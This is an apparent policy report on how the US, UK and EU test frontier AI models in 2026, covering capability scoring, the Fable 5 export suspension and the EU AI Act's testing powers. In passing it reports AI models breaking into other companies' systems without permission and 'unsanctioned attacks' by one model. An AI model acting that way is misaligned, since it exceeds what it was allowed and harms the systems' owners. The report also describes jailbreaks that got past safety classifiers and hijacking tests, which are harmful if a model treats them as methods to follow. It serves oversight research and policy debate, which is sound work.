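A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit the results, then puts them on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. A 400-point gain would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 91 per cent. Because the method estimates how hard each question is, CAISI can compare models that took different tests. It used the method to estimate DeepSeek's capture-the-flag score from a subset of the challenges.

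By this measure, GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking separately that month, and its estimate that recent open-weight models lag by four to seven months is consistent with CAISI's. A single score per model hides large differences between tests, since GLM-5.2 was level with the American models in mathematics but far behind them on PortBench.

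The hacking scores are probably lower bounds for all the models. CAISI limited each capture-the-flag attempt to one million "weighted" tokens, which count the model's output in full but give much less weight to most of its input. The true number of tokens could be several times higher, so the limit is hard to compare with AISI's. Still, AISI's results with higher limits suggest that more tokens would have raised the scores and perhaps widened Mythos Preview's lead. The set-up also affected the mathematics scores, which fell by 5 to 10 per cent without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended.

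CAISI then tested the safeguards, this time with the American models' filters switched on. It gave GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal motive, so criminals could apparently get its help by leaving out their motive. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured how detailed those answers were but did not check whether they were correct.

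CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the 31 publicly known attacks worked. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks that CAISI's software had tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American models. These results may reassure companies that use it as an assistant, but resistance to hijacking does not prevent somebody from downloading the model and retraining it to stop refusing requests.

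### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, the pause was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The order, which Trump had signed a week earlier, gave the classified testing of models' hacking ability to other agencies. CAISI was to continue testing and to share its results within government.

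Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help people attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. This concern is a good reason to keep the details of successful attacks secret, but a weaker reason to withhold scores. AISI had published scores for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 30 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He also supported a role for the National Security Agency and wanted it to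 work with CAISI.

On 17 July CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment without explaining why it was allowed to. Later that month it published a joint assessment with AISI of another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3. The simplest explanation is that the order applied mainly to American models, or to any model that a company supplies in confidence. Z.ai had already released GLM-5.2's weights publicly, so discussing the model would not breach a company's confidence, and the finding that China was behind suited the administration. Officials may instead have relaxed the order after Budd's letter, which stressed the value of reports on Chinese models.

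Neither explanation fits perfectly, because the GLM-5.2 assessment also contains scores for three American models. It shows that Mythos Preview was far better than its rivals at building browser attacks. The administration was evidently willing to publish some figures on American models' hacking ability as comparisons in a report about a Chinese model, but the public no longer gets reports devoted to American models.

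The reports on Chinese models may have become narrower too. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study whether Chinese models follow the party's talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on this.

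In his letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna also asked why CAISI had lost its directors, removed the details of its agreements and stopped its reports. He wanted answers by 1 September. He wrote in one passage that Fall had resigned and in another that the White House had reportedly ousted him.

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This was a fair description of the previous three months, but not of the whole period since June, because the centre published two assessments in July. Work done with the centre has also appeared under another organisation's name. On 28 October Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre. The questions have both legitimate and dangerous uses, and Scale keeps them private.

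Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on DualChem, FedScoop reports. The best model answered about 67 per cent of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a dangerous use. Such partnerships let a centre with few staff cover more subjects. But this one took 20 months from its announcement to its first test, and Scale also builds tests for private companies, so the government still needs people who can judge the results for themselves.

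### Closer to the White House

The Associated Press also reported on 8 November that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. Trump had announced the force in early October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

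Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Events in the spring and summer support this fear. The White House had removed a director, apparently in part because of where he used to work, and officials had stopped the centre's reports.

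Others think that working more closely with the White House could give the centre prominence and perhaps money. They also have a point, because when the government restricted Anthropic's models in the summer, CAISI had technical knowledge but little say, and people who could reach the president made the decisions. AISI benefits from similar access, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

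Unlike CAISSI, AISI still publishes results that companies dislike, such as its September finding on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks. CAISSI publishes nothing about American models, so outsiders have no way to notice if its conclusions change after a call from the White House. The informal arrangement had also brought no reported increase in funding by early November, so there was more evidence for the critics' fears than for the supporters' hopes.

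### Bills in Congress

No statute establishes the centre, which is partly why officials could rename and silence it so easily. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would write the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for it (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). It would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department.

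Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish risk assessments and hire an independent auditor licensed by the centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Guha and colleagues proposed a similar oversight body for AI auditors. Developers could still ignore an auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which lost it most Democratic support. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reports in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass. Its sponsors had not formally introduced it when Transformer described it that summer.

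Obernolte did introduce a smaller bill on 18 June. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the centre by law under another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with $20 million a year. Agreements with developers would stay voluntary, and the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. Federal and state authorities could not regulate a developer's related activities using information the developer had given the centre. Companies might share more as a result, but California could not act against a dangerous model based on what the centre had learned from its developer.

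The bill would also affect the dispute over publication by letting the director publish any evaluation he or she thought appropriate, though the centre would need a developer's consent to reveal information the developer had supplied. Other officials would then find it harder to halt publication, but they could still replace the director, as happened to Burns. The director would also gain a formal place in White House discussions of AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council rather than through an informal chain of command.

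The House science committee approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to 0. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that capped the bill's authorisation at $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 on technical experts hired outside the usual civil service rules.

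House Science Committee records show that members added a duty to assess AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, proposed and withdrew an amendment on repaying loans, which suggests that members were thinking about the Technology Modernization Fund money.

The bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to study whether the centre should leave NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in American products. The Department of Energy also has supercomputers and long experience of national security work. But developers already know and trust NIST, as Budd pointed out, and the centre depends on their cooperation. It could lose some of that cooperation by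 moving to a department that runs a military or builds nuclear weapons.

Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, told Transformer that the smaller bill's $20 million would let the centre do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". That is less than a quarter of AISI's annual budget, and Congress would still have to appropriate it each year. The committee's vote is the last action listed in the American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

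## Classified testing in the United States and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department's testing centre, called CAISI until autumn 2026, leads the US government's unclassified tests of AI models. Other agencies run the classified tests. An executive order of 2 June 2026 assigned the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, to judge which models are dangerously good at hacking. Ten days later, before the NSA's process existed, the Commerce Department used a different law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models.

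### Why some tests are secret

Suppose a tester asks Wren, the imaginary chatbot, a technical question about building a nuclear weapon, and Wren gives a confident, detailed answer. A tester who doesn't know how real weapons work can't tell whether Wren has revealed a secret or made something up. CAISI left a similar question open when it tested GLM-5.2 on biology. The people who could check Wren's answer about nuclear weapons hold security clearances, and the law forbids them from telling Wren's developer what they know.

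Anthropic therefore turned in April 2024 to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, from August 2025, the NNSA then drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

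Neither side could share its best test material, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy. Anthropic instead used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the classifier.

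In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of prompts correctly. Its errors were therefore all missed weapons prompts, equal to 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of the weapons prompts. This means weapons prompts made up about 73 per cent of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2), which in a set of 300 leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 4 per cent of harmless conversations would still have roughly a one in twenty-five chance of flagging none of those 80.

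That matters because almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear weapons is a student or has been reading the news. If there were 10,000 such people for every 10 with bad intentions, a 4 per cent error rate would produce 400 false alarms alongside nine or ten real ones. Anthropic got false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, where events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running.

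Anthropic gives no results from the NNSA's year of red teaming, so the public knows how well the filter sorts artificial prompts but not what Claude told the government's experts. Withholding them is reasonable for nuclear weapons, because a detailed account of a failure could help somebody repeat it.

The US AI Safety Institute tried to make this kind of expertise available for more tests. In November 2024 it set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with members from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together, so that a centre with a few dozen staff could call on a weapons physicist when it needed one. The taskforce was still part of CAISI's agreements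 with developers in May 2026, but the executive order that Trump signed a month later does not mention it.

### Executive Order 14409

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up both a classified benchmark to measure how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models. The benchmark was to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

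If Wren's developer chose to take part, it could ask the government whether a version still in development was covered. The director of the NSA would decide, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. If Wren was covered, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", chosen jointly by the developer and the government. These partners would use their early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Under the order, the organisations that should have such tools include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

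The 30-day period ends at the release to trusted partners, although some accounts say it ends at the public launch. The order doesn't specify what the government or the developer should do if the tests go badly. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asks what would happen if the 30 days ran out before officials had finished testing, or while they and the developer still disagreed about a repair. As written, the order would let the developer go ahead. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it out of concern that it would stifle innovation.

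The order also states that its section on testing does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. Officials therefore cannot use that section to block Wren, but this does not prevent them from using another law.

Keeping the scheme voluntary avoided a legal problem. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, reviewed the laws a president might use to make companies submit models for vetting and found none that fitted. They thought even the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used for his reporting rule, would probably not let the government make a company hand over a model. They proposed a voluntary test lasting two or three weeks and expected companies to agree because none would want to have skipped it before a wave of attacks. Trump's order resembles their proposal, except that they wanted CAISI to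 test models with publicly disclosed evaluations, whereas the order makes the benchmark classified and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provides no new money and does not define a covered frontier model. Dangerous models could escape review if their developers declined to take part or the criteria were too narrow. The review would also put sensitive details of many companies' models in government systems, making those systems an attractive target for spies. CISA, one of the three lead agencies, had lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center.

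The benchmark covers only hacking ability, so it would not measure help with biological weapons or whether a model attacks systems without permission. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, notes that the White House finalized the tests days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. A test of ability would show that such a model could break into systems, but not that it would do so without permission.

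### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). On 4 August several companies reviewed the final version at the White House, and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that officials would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

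According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from people briefed on the meetings, a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a check before release would be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. Excluding open models makes sense mainly because the best ones are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to send them to the NSA.

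On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued four government offices on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that new frontier models were already going through the secret review. Later in September, officials asked American companies to let the US government test new models before the UK's AI Security Institute, which suggested that some such review was operating.

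The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there was no sign of a published text by early December. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models the NSA has tested, how many were covered, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

### From Amazon's test to the export directive

Some security officials distrusted Anthropic before it launched Fable 5. In April 2026 the company had given Claude Mythos Preview to 12 partners, and later to many more, so they could fix their software before hackers had a similar tool. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration approved a list of 111 further organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications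 company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers to block requests and answers related to hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and others had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

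Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models on its cloud service and has invested at least $13 billion in the company, did its own tests. Its researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past the classifiers, and the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

How serious the jailbreak was depends on what the classifiers were meant to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had set them to block many requests it believed to be harmless, allowing only those that looked clearly safe. A jailbreak could therefore get past the classifiers without producing anything dangerous. Anthropic thought this was all Amazon had done, while officials thought Amazon had obtained dangerous output.

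On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

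The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main requirement, that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was.

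American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons, some of them stronger than Anthropic's account suggests. The letter's formal reason was the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a related worry that China could copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. These concerns go beyond the jailbreak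 and help explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed Anthropic's response. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. A senior official told *Politico* that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reproduces the statement. *Politico*'s *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that officials had also presented Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt that they had "proof".

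Officials told Axios they had singled out one company because no other model was a national security threat, as none surpassed the standard set by Mythos. They said models at or above that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its own defences.

This argument is serious because Fable 5 was Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, so anyone who got past the filters might reach the best hacking model then available. Thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak do not prove that none exists, and by December 2025 AISI had found one in every system it had tested. If officials waited for proof that a catastrophic jailbreak existed, an attacker might be the one to provide it. If Anthropic did dismiss the report, officials had good reason to doubt that it would take the next one more seriously.

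The decision's weakness is the evidence behind it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that issues export controls, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the Commerce Department and named CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). Nobody has published such an evaluation. Jassy called on Thursday and the letter came on Friday, so any study of Amazon's specific finding must have taken about a day. The government may have relied on earlier work on Mythos, which would fit the NSA's earlier push for controls, but that work could not have shown whether the new jailbreak was serious.

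Some critics suspected that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military use of its models, which had gone on since the winter, was another motive for the suspension. Sacks denied any connection, but the bad relations clearly did not help. In Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026), an official complains that some colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic a chance now felt betrayed. Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that the government had received several notices and did not object.

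### The security experts' letter

On 14 June, cybersecurity leaders published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security start-up, organised it. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the letter called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". Two days later, the letter had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

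The signatories argued that Amazon had got Fable 5 to review code for security flaws, which defenders do every day, and that other public models would do the same without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report when Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions any ordinary defender would ask.

In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos says that only the Mythos models could turn the discovery of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack, and that a user could not give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and tell it to find every security bug. Amazon did not claim to have done either.

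Anthropic's tests later supported the signatories' factual claims. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. So the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker nothing new. But the tests do not rule out that the same technique, with more effort, could have obtained something worse. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capability unique to Mythos, and no published evidence contradicts that, though Anthropic was not a neutral judge.

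"Not uniquely good" also needs qualification. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead of its nearest rival at building browser attacks, and Stamos himself called Mythos probably the best model for finding bugs. His stronger point was that defenders needed Mythos too, and that banning an American model would not stop criminals from using Chinese ones.

### How access came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick 12 questions. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision, whether other public models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

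On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He wrote that suitable safeguards were in place but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, citing his bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

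In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, computing power for official tests, and staff to work alongside the testers.

Anthropic also writes that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the ban. The White House had stopped CAISI's public reports that month, so outsiders have only the tested company's account and can't check it.

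The suspension also changed what "voluntary" meant under Executive Order 14409. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not risk defying the White House again. Kessler came close to saying the same when a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. He answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also confirmed that such a letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which would review an application for an export licence.

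The legal basis for those tools is uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that Congress had not designed them for models that people use over the internet, and he called the letter's legal ground "very shaky". Anthropic complied with the letter, so no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

### What a published standard would have changed

In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos compared the suspension to the grounding of an aircraft. He told Hendrix (2026) that when American regulators ground a Boeing plane, the company knows which rule it has broken and what it must do to fly again. Anthropic knew neither. It had itself called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

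Whether a published standard would have kept Fable 5 online depends on what it required. The table applies four possible rules to the public evidence.

| Possible rule | Result for Fable 5 in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Withdraw a model if anyone gets past its safeguards | Withdrawn, along with nearly every other leading model |
| Withdraw it if a jailbreak gives attackers something that other public models do not | Stays online |
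| Withdraw it if a jailbreak produces complete, working attacks | Stays online |
| Review any model as capable as Mythos before release, whatever its safeguards | Reviewed before 9 June, with the result unknown |

The third rule is close to the one Stamos proposed. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, drafted a more detailed proposal that would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion but might score high on the third, because it consisted largely of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The companies would still have to decide how to weight the criteria, and they have an obvious interest in a scale on which few jailbreaks count as severe.

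The fourth rule matches what officials said they wanted, and Executive Order 14409 moves towards it. But even if the framework had been ready in June, it might not have prevented the crisis. Amazon found the jailbreak after the release, when most jailbreaks turn up, and the order covers only the weeks before a release.

A standard would have helped most with the process. Anthropic could have learned which finding concerned the government, who would judge a fix and how long it had to make one, instead of getting 90 minutes. The House members' questions about how to lift the controls would have had answers on the first day. A standard would have helped less with the fear of foreign spies, because a rule about jailbreaks does not determine whether a South Korean company should have Mythos. Deciding that would require published criteria for trusted partners, which the order does not provide.

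### One agency sets the threshold and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA's double role. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu writes that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The order's wording supports this, except that it includes a duty to consult. Nobody outside the government could tell whether the threshold was so high that dangerous models escaped review or so low that harmless ones were delayed.

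Liu suggests bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in AI and computer security. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they would gain nothing by passing a model. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners.

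There are strong security reasons to keep the tests secret. A benchmark may contain unrepaired flaws in real software, so publishing it would help attackers. Developers could also train their models on the questions, or teach the models to fail. A foreign government might learn from a published threshold how much hacking ability the United States believes it can withstand. The proposed centres would address these concerns because they could see the secret material without releasing it.

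The assessors would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. A laboratory that depends on defence contracts might hesitate to report that the NSA had set its threshold badly. It would probably catch technical mistakes, such as a token budget too small to show what a model can do, but it would be a weaker check on a political decision. To strengthen that check, Congress could require the assessors to report to its intelligence committees as well as to the agencies.

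None of the reasons for secrecy applies to the whole framework. The White House could keep the benchmark classified and publish the rules on who decides, how long a review may take, how much of the evidence a developer may see and how it can appeal. Those rules would not reveal software flaws or help an attacker. The NNSA did something harder when it turned secret knowledge about nuclear weapons into a list that a private company could read and use.

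## The European Union: reporting duties with a power to test

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models and report the results, and it lets officials demand a model and test it themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In the first four months, the Commission used that power to ask companies questions.

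### What developers must test and report

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. If Wren is above the EU threshold, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, test it adversarially, and document the tests. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect Wren from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

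California's SB 53 makes a developer summarise its risk assessments but sets no minimum amount of testing. Article 55 does require adversarial testing, though it doesn't specify how hard the testers must try, so a developer could still run a weak test and document it carefully.

A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers can sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, or show in another way that they comply with the Act. Under the code, signatories should send the AI Office a report on each new model that covers the risks, tests and safeguards and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Their elicitation should also match what a realistic attacker could manage, much like the standard that Google DeepMind's researchers proposed.

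Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable because few organisations can do the work, but the developer does the searching and has a reason not to search hard.

The code's incident rules would have covered more of the events of summer 2026 than California's definition does. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. But the reports go to the AI Office, not the public.

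### The power to demand documents, and then the model

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to draw up, and any other information it needs to check compliance. In each request, the Commission must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to its *Article 91* page.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting a board of EU member states. It may test for compliance only if the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks without meeting that condition, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists.

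The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access officials can demand. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. For Wren, officials could ask for the connection customers' software uses, the source code, the model's weights or the computers that host it. They could also ask to inspect and change Wren's internal state while it runs, and to have every level of access the developer gives its employees.

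The regulation forbids constraints that "materially impede" a proper evaluation. It doesn't mention reduced-safeguard versions by name, but if the developer's own staff can use one, officials presumably can too. With the weights, officials could also retrain Wren to stop refusing requests.

Two smaller provisions address common problems for testers. The Commission can set a minimum speed and volume for Wren's answers, since it might otherwise be unable to run long tests with large token budgets. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see the questions and train Wren to answer them well. On paper, the Commission has better access than AISI can count on under its voluntary agreements.

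Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Refusing to provide access can itself lead to a fine.

The Commission's enforcement options depend partly on whether it has tested the model. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In an urgent case, the implementing regulation lets it keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation. A regulator that can't test would therefore find it hardest to use the moderate option of ordering a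 developer to reduce a risk.

### The first four months of enforcement

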